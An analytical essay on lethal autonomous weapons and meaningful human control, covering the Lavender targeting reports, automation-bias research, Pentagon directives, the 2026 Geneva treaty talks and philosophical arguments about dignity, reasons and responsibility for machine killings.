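The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in the sequence of events, which is a poor measure of control. An officer hurrying through a list of names is in the loop, while the crew of a ship's missile-defence gun is only on it, yet the crew can be surer of what they are shooting at. An army can keep a good deal of control even with nobody in or on the loop if it sends the weapon to a stretch of desert containing only enemy radars. Vocabulary is a problem in American policy too. Tan (2026), in *The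 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the premise that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

To have real control over a weapon, a person needs to know what it is about to attack and what is near the target, and needs enough time to think before it strikes, the authority to refuse, and a working way to stop the weapon. If any one of these is missing, the others are of little use. The commander in the example had full authority and plenty of time, but after launch she could not see the bus or contact the drone.

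People can exercise some control before launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of an earlier round of the Geneva talks asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. This is reasonable where the surroundings are stable. A commander who knows that a fenced airfield will hold only military aircraft for the next half hour knows most of what matters in advance, but she knows much less about what will be on a road.

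The December draft relied heavily on controls set in advance. It included limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out on its own. States were also to ensure that the weapon could not significantly change its mission without human intervention, for example by learning during the operation. People had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it had to have a mechanism such as self-destruction, so either was enough. A drone with no radio link could meet that requirement with a two-hour timer, but the timer would not have protected the passengers on the bus.

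### What approval meant with Lavender

Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is the best-known account of how little a person's approval can involve. The +972 Magazine article investigates the Israeli decision-support system of the same name.

Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. The officers said the army then let them adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target,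 mostly to confirm that it was a man.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it. The army did not attack everyone the system marked, so neither figure is a count of deaths. Checking a target's sex catches only the errors that put a woman on the list. It would miss nearly all the other errors that Abraham's sources described, such as listing men who shared a name or nickname with a militant, police and civil defence workers, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas member.

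According to the same investigation, the army largely decided proportionality in advance by allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. The proportionality rule requires an officer to weigh each strike's harm against its advantage, and an officer who applies a fixed allowance no longer does so.

The Israeli military denied most of this. It called Lavender a database and said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the conditions of international law and the army's own directives.

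The two accounts are partly compatible, since a database that combines sources can also produce a ranking, and an army can require independent checks that hurried officers don't carry out. On the numbers, the public has the word of six insiders against that of the army they served in. Logs showing how long each approval took and how often officers rejected a name would do much to settle the dispute, but the army has not published any. If the six are right, officers could stop a strike by declining to approve it, but they lacked the time and knowledge to use that power well. Abraham's sources also described constant pressure from above to produce more targets.

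### Who accepts a machine's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, could produce the same result without any pressure from superiors. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They then received a recommendation said to come from either a human analyst or an AI system, with varying descriptions of how well the adviser had performed in testing, and could keep or change their answer.

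Horowitz and Kahn compared participants' switching with their knowledge and experience of AI. People with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and the description of the adviser also affected switching.

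The practical worry is that an officer who takes a short course on a targeting system may learn to trust it without learning where it fails. This extrapolates from the experiment, whose participants were members of the public looking at aircraft on a screen, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for an answer. Professional training might make officers more careful than the participants, and fatigue might make them less careful. Changing an answer is also not always a mistake, since good advice should change some minds. The experiment does support the claim that two people with the same role in the decision and the same screen can exercise quite different amounts of judgement.

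### Delegation in medicine, credit and policing

People already let software make serious decisions outside war. An automated insulin pump reads a diabetic's blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts the dose without anyone's approval, and a large overdose can kill. Pumps and weapons can both make irreversible errors, but the patient has chosen the pump, benefits from it and can disconnect it, and the manufacturer and the doctor are trying to keep the patient alive.

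In consumer credit, the law has dealt with a problem much like Lavender's. European data protection law gives people a general right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even if a person at the lender makes the final decision. Where the law does allow automated decisions, a rejected borrower can often ask for a human review and contest the result.

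Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter's picture. People approved every step, including the arrest. He spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on face-recognition results alone. Williams could show that the match was wrong and obtain a settlement because the mistake had not killed him.

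A person whom an autonomous weapon targets in war has not agreed to its use, gains nothing from it, usually doesn't know about it and cannot appeal. The legal threshold for killing is also lower in war than in policing. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, so its legality depends on what the suspect is doing at that moment, whereas a soldier may generally kill an enemy combatant who is asleep. Membership of a category can therefore be enough to make a killing in war lawful, and target-recognition software sorts things into categories. This makes killing in war easier to delegate than killing by police, and it leaves a person in the wrong category with very little protection. Even in war, soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight, but a classifier trained on uniforms and rifles could easily fail to recognize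 either.

The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons for use against people could spread from armies to law enforcement, where belonging to a category of people is not enough to justify killing someone. A separate moral question is whether delegating a killing to a machine is wrong in itself, even when the target is lawful.

### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the automation bias experiment, presented the changes as a Pentagon official and told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The word "appropriate" sensibly lets a commander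 supervise a weapon closely over a city and very little at sea, but outsiders can't easily tell from it when a weapon would fail to meet that standard.

The Pentagon plans to give AI a larger role in targeting than it has now. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report. The doctrine says that a person initiates actions in present systems, and it envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop rather than in it. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

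The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed, but it doesn't provide them. It tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area. Some targeting specialists told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes, for instance if software compared a proposed target with public maps and flagged anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would give that person more information and leave the decision to them. The Pentagon had recently begun investigating a strike on an elementary school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children.

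The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, which is about the future. Whether it is true today depends on what counts as AI, because the Phalanx guns on American warships can select and fire at incoming missiles by themselves, using fixed rules. Keeping a human in the loop also doesn't rule out what Abraham described, because the officers in that account were in the loop.

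The next version of the directive should show how much of this becomes policy. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which ordered the update, as mainly an instruction to adopt AI faster. The memorandum allowed 90 days for the update, until 3 September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline. No new version seems to have become public by late November, so the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) remains the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline, or finished a revision and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

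CSIS proposes that the update define the weapon to include the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. If the Pentagon agreed, systems like Lavender, which choose targets for a human pilot to hit, could face the same reviews as an autonomous drone.

### The expert text in Geneva

International negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Its expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a set of elements for a possible agreement, and adopted them at the start of September 2026.

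The adopted text defines lethal autonomous weapons by what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. It also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. During the negotiations in March, the American delegation had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Good faith describes a commander's state of mind. The commander in the bus example acted in good faith, but whether she had control depends on what she could see and stop.

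Delegations weakened other parts of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the removal of ethical considerations and references to design and development to Russia and the United States, among others. The final text also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A month earlier, the ICRC had rightly called the draft's requirements on these points essential. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will do has no sound basis for approving its use. The ICRC had also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft lacked.

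One deletion shows how hard it is to write an agreement without knowing whether it will be binding. Under one paragraph of the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, but that "should" might have weakened obligations states already have. So he removed the paragraph and left it for possible future negotiations.

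Governments also interpret the remaining wording differently. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. A state could accept the text on those terms and still send out the drone in the bus example.

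### The November conference and the two-year mandate

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

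Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much open. Austria warned in September that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said that the weapons could become common in military use and hard to remove before any law dealt with them specifically.

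At the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that international humanitarian law already applies in full and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful to civilians. India wanted to avoid stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research, and favoured more time for discussion. The United States said much legal and technical work remained, such as working out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings.

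Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already applies. The rule of proportionality covers the bus, and nobody at the Geneva talks disputes that. But existing law sets no maximum search time and leaves open whether the commander must be able to recall the drone. A treaty could settle both. It would be hard to verify, because an inspector can rarely tell from a wreck whether a person or the weapon selected the target. Limits on area and duration would be easier to check, because an army can write them into its orders and keep the records for investigators.

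Some governments stood between the camps, and reports of their positions differ. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, lists France with Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. In September, however, France had said it could accept a mandate to negotiate and had offered to work towards whatever could win consensus. The summary also lists China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

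Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the talks ran until after four on Saturday morning. The conference's Swiss president said it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will work on an instrument through 2027 and 2028. A News reports that in 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

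Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A News reported that the ICRC pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. For now, the mandate commits governments to more work, and the consensus rule that blocked a treaty in November will still apply in 2028.

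Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots has suggested using the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. South Africa, which wants a treaty, has warned that leaving the convention would deepen the divisions between states. The United States and Russia could not block a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but they would not have to join it.

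## Dignity and responsibility: the moral case against delegation

Most of the debate in Geneva is about whether autonomous weapons can obey the law of armed conflict. Many opponents would reject even a weapon that obeyed it perfectly. They hold that it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, even when the victim is an enemy soldier whom a human soldier could lawfully shoot. Philosophers have defended this view by appealing to the victim's dignity, the reasons for which one person may kill another, and the difficulty of finding anyone to blame when a machine kills wrongly.

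### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made the argument from dignity in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He assumed for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could comply with the law and would save lives overall. He wrote that it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill and when, and that if so, no benefit could justify using them. He started from the belief that a human being must decide whether to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each death.

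Heyns drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who finds in the law of armed conflict an implicit requirement that a person decide on each use of lethal force. For Asaro, any death that results from a machine's decision is arbitrary, however well the machine chooses. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) quotes a later version from Heyns, in Kant's terms, on which the weapon reduces its target to an object that has to be destroyed. Some governments have since adopted the argument in Geneva, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). It has roughly this form:

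1. Killing someone is permissible, even in war, only if whoever decides on it recognises that person as a human being whose life has worth.
2. When an autonomous weapon attacks someone, the machine decides on the killing.
3. A machine cannot recognise anyone in this way.
4. Therefore it is wrong to kill anyone with an autonomous weapon, including lawful targets.

Few people dispute the claim about machines, since a detector that labels something "person" has only matched it to its training pictures.

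In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) doubts that the word "dignity" adds anything to the argument against these weapons. He calls it an essentially open concept, which is why governments that agree on little else can all sign treaties containing it. According to Zając, Birnbacher replies that saying an act violates dignity only repeats that the act is wrong, unless the speaker can also name a basic right that it violates. A civilian attacked by a drone can name one, but then the complaint is that the weapon broke the law, and Heyns had assumed the weapon would obey the law. Birnbacher thinks soldiers have no complaint because they are "part of the game".

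Zając defends autonomous weapons too, but he rejects that last step. Soldiers do have rights about how they die, since an enemy may not kill them by treachery or with needless suffering. They might also have a right not to die by a machine's choice, but that right needs an argument. Lim (2019) points out in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting that the weapons threaten dignity assumes what it is supposed to prove.

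Older weapons make it hard to argue that autonomous weapons violate dignity because no human recognises the victim as a person. A gun crew 20 kilometres behind the front fires shells at map coordinates and never sees the soldiers in the trench. A bomber crew at high altitude sees a roof at most, and a soldier who buries a mine may be home before anyone steps on it. None of them recognises the victim as a person any more than a drone's commander could claim to. Heyns accepted that landmines have the same problem and thought it was one of the reasons governments banned them, but he did not propose to ban artillery.

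His best answer is that a gun crew decides to fire at a particular place now, so somebody at least has a moment to think about the people there. This is a real difference between a howitzer and a drone that searches for two hours, but it is a difference in time and knowledge. A commander who sends a drone against a trench for the next three minutes has had as much chance to think about the soldiers in it as the gun crew has. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, by a philosopher at Loyola University New Orleans, describes the general problem that opponents have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity.

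The demand for recognition is also very strict. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch has written that an actor must truly understand the value of a life, and what its loss means, before taking it. Zając replies that hardly any soldier in history has met this standard, even among those who fought well in a just cause, and that no court could check whether a soldier had met it. He thinks soldiers have a right to certain treatment from their enemies, but no right to have their enemies think certain thoughts. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) similarly argues that nobody requires human soldiers to weigh each killing.

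The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who opposes these weapons, thinks their use fails to respect the enemy's humanity. But he concedes in *Robots and respect* that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the weapon is just the means by which a commander kills, the charge of disrespect rests largely on convention. Conventions can still matter. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, but armies punish it because it expresses contempt. If most people think that a machine's victim dies like vermin, a government that uses such machines knowingly expresses contempt too. But people may get used to these weapons, as they got used to submarines, and then the objection would no longer apply.

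The dignity argument about mercy is harder to dismiss. Near the end of the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant saw Confederate troops crowding over a bridge and did not bring up his artillery. He wrote that he "had not the heart" to fire on defeated, fleeing men, though the law would have let him. Heyns feared that machines built to meet the legal minimum could never show such mercy. Zając considers this the only dignity argument that is both valid and distinct from other objections, but he doesn't think it justifies a ban, because sparing some people can harm others. Grant's men had to fight the same troops again within the week. Programmers could also write some restraint into a weapon, such as a rule against attacking soldiers who have thrown away their rifles. Such a rule wouldn't be mercy, but the difference might not matter to the soldiers it spared.

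Some people who want a ban put little weight on dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports prohibition but calls the risk to dignity only one reason among many, and not the most compelling. Dignity can also be used to argue for autonomous weapons. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* notes that imprecise weapons often left soldiers to die slowly and in misery, so a weapon that kills at once might degrade them less. But a precise weapon with a human pilot would have the same advantage.

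### The right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser moved the discussion in 2015 from the victim to the killer's motives. Their argument has two parts, and the part about reasons goes as follows:

1. Whoever chooses to kill a particular person must do so for the right reasons, for example because that person is taking part in an attack.
2. An autonomous weapon chooses which particular person to kill.
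3. A machine cannot act for reasons.
4. Therefore there is something wrong with the killing, even if the target is lawful.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat the conclusion as a serious consideration that others can outweigh. They support it by imagining a sociopath in the army who obeys every rule of war but is never moved by moral reasons. They think we would be uneasy about sending him to kill, and more uneasy about a government that made a policy of recruiting men like him. An autonomous weapon would be like him, because it would follow its instructions without being moved by moral reasons.

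It is fairly clear that present weapons don't act for reasons. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reason why something happened from a consideration that somebody acted on. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping explains their absence, but it isn't a consideration they acted on. Similarly, a detector's score of 0.93 explains why a drone dived at a truck, but the drone did not treat the shells in the truck as a reason to destroy it.

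Zając attacks the demand for right reasons instead. He suspects we distrust the sociopath because nobody could be sure a real one would follow the rules, whereas a machine might give us that certainty. He also separates the worth of an act from the credit a person deserves for it. If the sociopath helps save a country from an invader, its people are safe whatever his motives were. Soldiers enlist for the pay, for adventure or because their fathers did, so a strict test of motive would disqualify most of the people who have fought on the right side of wars.

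The commander does act for reasons, and it matters whether they are enough. Suppose an officer orders a sniper to shoot the first enemy soldier who crosses a bridge. Neither knows who it will be. Their reason, that the enemy is using the bridge to attack, applies equally to whoever comes first, so they don't need a further reason for killing him in particular. A commander who sends a drone against a column of tanks is in much the same position. Zając says the simplest weapons could act as a transmission belt for the intentions of the people who programmed them.

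But if the first man across has his hands up, the sniper will see it and the drone may not. If the drone then kills him, nobody has a good reason for the killing, because the machine never has one and the commander's reason applied to men who were attacking. Her reason is therefore enough only if it still applies when the weapon strikes, which depends on how narrow the target category is and how long the weapon searches. This weakens the argument a good deal, because the remaining objection is to broad and lengthy searches, not to machines as such.

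### Nobody to blame

Sparrow's best-known argument dates from 2007 and begins with a war crime. As Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, quote it, an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues:

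1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly bear the blame for the wrongful deaths it is likely to cause.
2. The programmers cannot, because they built a system that learns from experience and they could not predict what it would do.
3. The commander cannot, because she did not control which target the system would attack.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
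5. Nobody else is a better candidate, so armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow considers a future machine that could be punished because it is complex enough to suffer. But such a machine's life would matter morally, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests a less demanding test, the ability to respond to blame, which a robot that can tell combatants from civilians could also learn. An army would want that ability, but a robot that corrects itself after a reprimand has only been retrained, and the victim's family would hardly see that as justice.

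Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who has some understanding but not enough to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and people readily blame Kony for the killings those children committed. An adult who gives a learner the car keys and walks away is negligent for the same reason. An officer who sends out a machine that isn't competent to judge a surrender is therefore to blame for what it does.

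Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders can still control whether a weapon inflicts harm without steering it, and so can be responsible because they are in command. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them is incoherent. Either the machine really decides, and we can blame it, or its decisions are those of the people who designed and deployed it. Children seem to fit neither option, because they make decisions but are only partly responsible for them. But Robillard is surely right that the decisions of a drone with an object detector belong to people.

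Predictability is also a matter of degree. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, place weapons on a spectrum from entirely predictable to completely unpredictable, and doubt that any army would use a completely unpredictable one. If a commander knows that her drone's detector mistakes one tractor in 50 for a tank, she can foresee that it will hit some tractors, though not which ones. Sparrow's premise about the commander is true only of failures that nobody had reason to expect.

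Simpson and Müller admit that such failures will leave some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but they deny that this rules the weapons out. They compare a weapon to a bridge, which engineers must build to withstand certain loads and floods. The engineers are at fault if it collapses within those limits because they skimped on concrete. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, nobody is at fault, because the money needed to withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere. They argue that a weapon would also have a required level of reliability. Engineers would be at fault for building below it, commanders for using the weapon outside the conditions it was meant for, and officials for failing to regulate it. But if morality allows a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death.

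They set two conditions on the required level. The weapons must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technically feasible. They argue that if both conditions hold, the civilians themselves have reason to accept the weapons.

### Blame, prosecution and compensation

People who say that nobody is responsible for a death can mean that nobody is morally at fault, that no court can convict anyone, or that nobody owes the family anything. A case of human error shows that one of these can be true without the others. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel for their part in the attack. Nobody faced criminal charges, because military investigators concluded that the crew had not known they were firing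 at a hospital. The United States also made payments to the families.

Autonomous weapons make the most difference in criminal law. Prosecutors who charge someone with attacking civilians generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and a commander who honestly expected her drone to hit tanks had neither. Command responsibility covers superiors who did nothing when they knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime. A machine does not plan crimes, and in his United Nations report Heyns questions whether commanders would understand its programming well enough for a court to convict them. The law would therefore have to change to cover a commander who recklessly trusted the machine. Kunduz shows that human errors often escape criminal liability too.

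A state owes compensation when its armed forces break the law of armed conflict, even if no individual is found guilty and whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Collecting that compensation is difficult. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* counts the right to a remedy among the rights that fully autonomous weapons threaten. Heyns points out that relatives who wanted to sue a manufacturer would have to do it in a foreign country, often without the money. If a lawful attack kills bystanders, the state usually owes no compensation.

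Heyns suggested several remedies, including naming the responsible person before the weapon is used, fitting the weapon with a recorder and reviewing the footage after every lethal attack. Armies could adopt all of these without a treaty. But a recorder is little use on a drone that blows itself up and has no radio link to send the footage first.

### Arkin's case for machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier instead of a real one. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

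Heyns, though an opponent, set out the case for machines fairly. A robot doesn't kill out of revenge, panic or prejudice. It doesn't rape, and it won't torture anyone unless somebody programs it to. A frightened soldier who meets an unknown figure in a doorway may shoot at once to save his own life, but a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can go closer and fire only if the figure fires first. It can also record everything it does. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each intended attack and blocks any that would break the laws of war or the mission's orders. Some lawyers argue that if machines with such a governor obeyed the law better than soldiers, armies might even have a duty to use them.

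Part of this advantage comes from keeping soldiers out of danger. A remotely piloted drone does that too, so its pilot isn't afraid of dying either. The advice to let the enemy shoot first suits a robot with a gun, but a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia can only attack by blowing itself up. The governor also can't protect surrendering soldiers if the detector doesn't recognise surrender.

People can also commit atrocities calmly. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that accounts of more humane machines are too abstract and idealised, and that autonomous weapons would make killing routine and erode the moral restraint of the people who order it. A government that wanted a massacre could build autonomous weapons without an ethical governor.

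Arkin's claim is an empirical one. To test it, an investigator would need to compare soldiers and machines on the same kind of mission, in similar places and with equally good intelligence. The comparison would have to count failed missions, since a drone that never fires would otherwise look safe, and it would have to include people who were wounded or surrendering. If soldiers killed a civilian on 4 per cent of missions and machines on 2 per cent, the investigator would need about 1,100 missions by each to have a four-in-five chance of telling this difference from luck with the usual statistical test.

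Simpson and Müller noted in 2015 that scientists on both sides were mostly defending, or just asserting, their best estimates. The public record since then consists of a handful of disputed strikes, too few to replace those estimates. The survey that Arkin cites is good evidence that soldiers misbehave, but it doesn't show that a machine would do better. Makers of self-driving cars have much better evidence, because a company such as Waymo can count its crashes per million miles and compare them with those of human drivers in the same cities.

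### Half as many civilians

Suppose evidence eventually shows that soldiers would kill 40 civilians over 1,000 missions, while an autonomous weapon would kill 20 and do the job equally well.

This doesn't refute Heyns's argument from dignity, since he assumed from the start that the weapons might save lives. Some opponents of the weapons value the argument for that reason. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that engineers may one day answer an objection about civilian deaths with better software, but not one about dignity. But anyone who treats dignity as overriding now has to accept 20 more dead civilians for its sake. As Heyns explained in later work, the right to dignity mainly protects the people the weapon targets. These are enemy soldiers, who will probably die either way. It is hard to believe that a soldier's claim to die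 by a human decision outweighs the lives of 20 people who aren't fighting.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that their objection can be outweighed. They say a machine that made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers might be permissible on balance, and one that halved the deaths seems to qualify. Their argument still gives an army a reason to prefer human soldiers if the death tolls would be similar.

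The responsibility gap does not justify a ban here either. If it did, an army would have to accept 40 deaths instead of 20 so that prosecutors would have somebody to charge, and judging by Kunduz, they often wouldn't charge anyone. The gap does support conditions on use, such as a named commander and a fund for victims' families.

However, a policy that reduces total deaths can still be unjust. Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts everyone's risk to 1 in a million, which lowers expected deaths to 20. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, one in the large group and ten in the small one, but the policy seems unfair to the small group, whose risk rises fivefold for the benefit of everyone else.

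The machine could do the same. Imagine that the 1,000 missions take place around 10,000 civilians, of whom 1,000 are farmers who carry long tools. If soldiers kill 40 civilians and the risk is spread evenly, each person's risk is 0.4 per cent. If the machine kills 20, and 15 of them are farmers, a farmer's risk rises to 1.5 per cent, while everyone else's falls below 0.06 per cent. The machine halves total deaths but nearly quadruples the risk to farmers. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning the farmers could object, so an army would have to show that the risk had fallen for each group and not only on average.

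Better recognition of civilians doesn't prove that a machine should fire by itself, because the same software could warn a soldier that the man in the field is holding a hoe. If soldiers with this help also killed only 20 civilians, delegation would save no additional lives, and the arguments from dignity, reasons and responsibility would all favour leaving the decision to the soldier. A separate case for delegation exists only where a person would make the results worse or can't take part because the enemy is jamming the radio link.

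### Cars and hospitals

The responsibility gap also arises with civilian AI. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If a hospital's program overlooks a fatal infection, the programmers, the doctor and the software are as hard to blame as their counterparts in Sparrow's example. But the patient's family can sue in a local court, and the hospital is probably insured. The family of someone killed in an enemy drone attack usually has no local court in which to sue and no insured defendant.

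The arguments from dignity and reasons hardly apply to these accidents, because neither the car nor the hospital program selected anyone to die. For the same reason, they don't apply to the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia if the drone hit the building by mistake. They come closer to applying when a hospital has one ventilator left and uses software to choose which of two patients gets it, because the program sorts people by their data and one of them dies as a result. Even then, the hospital is trying to save as many patients as it can, and it would treat both if it had a second ventilator.

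## Speed and the limits of human supervision

Sometimes there isn't time for a person to make the final decision. This is one of the main military arguments for autonomous weapons, but "speed" in this argument can mean how fast a weapon flies, how fast it decides, or how fast a force finds and attacks one target after another.

Human supervision of a weapon depends more on how fast the weapon selects targets than on how fast it flies. A detector can pick out a truck in a fraction of a second, long before a person has looked at the picture. Flight speed matters only when it shortens the time between the choice of a target and the impact. A rifle bullet is far faster than any drone, yet rifles are easy to supervise because the soldier chooses the target before firing.

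The rate of successive attacks depends on the whole force, not just its weapons. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV. A general could double the tempo without faster drones by having software propose twice as many targets to the same officers.

### When a veto is useful

A supervisor's veto over an attack that a weapon has already begun is useful only if

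time to notice + time to understand + time to send a stop command < time to impact.

Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, about 28 metres a second, and sends video to a supervisor. If it recognises a vehicle from a kilometre away, it will hit the vehicle 36 seconds later. A supervisor who takes 5 seconds to notice the alert, 20 to study the picture and 2 to send the command to abort has 9 seconds to spare. If the drone recognises the vehicle only at 300 metres, it hits after 11 seconds, while the supervisor is still studying the picture. A faster radio link would hardly help, because noticing the alert and studying the picture take 25 of the supervisor's 27 seconds.

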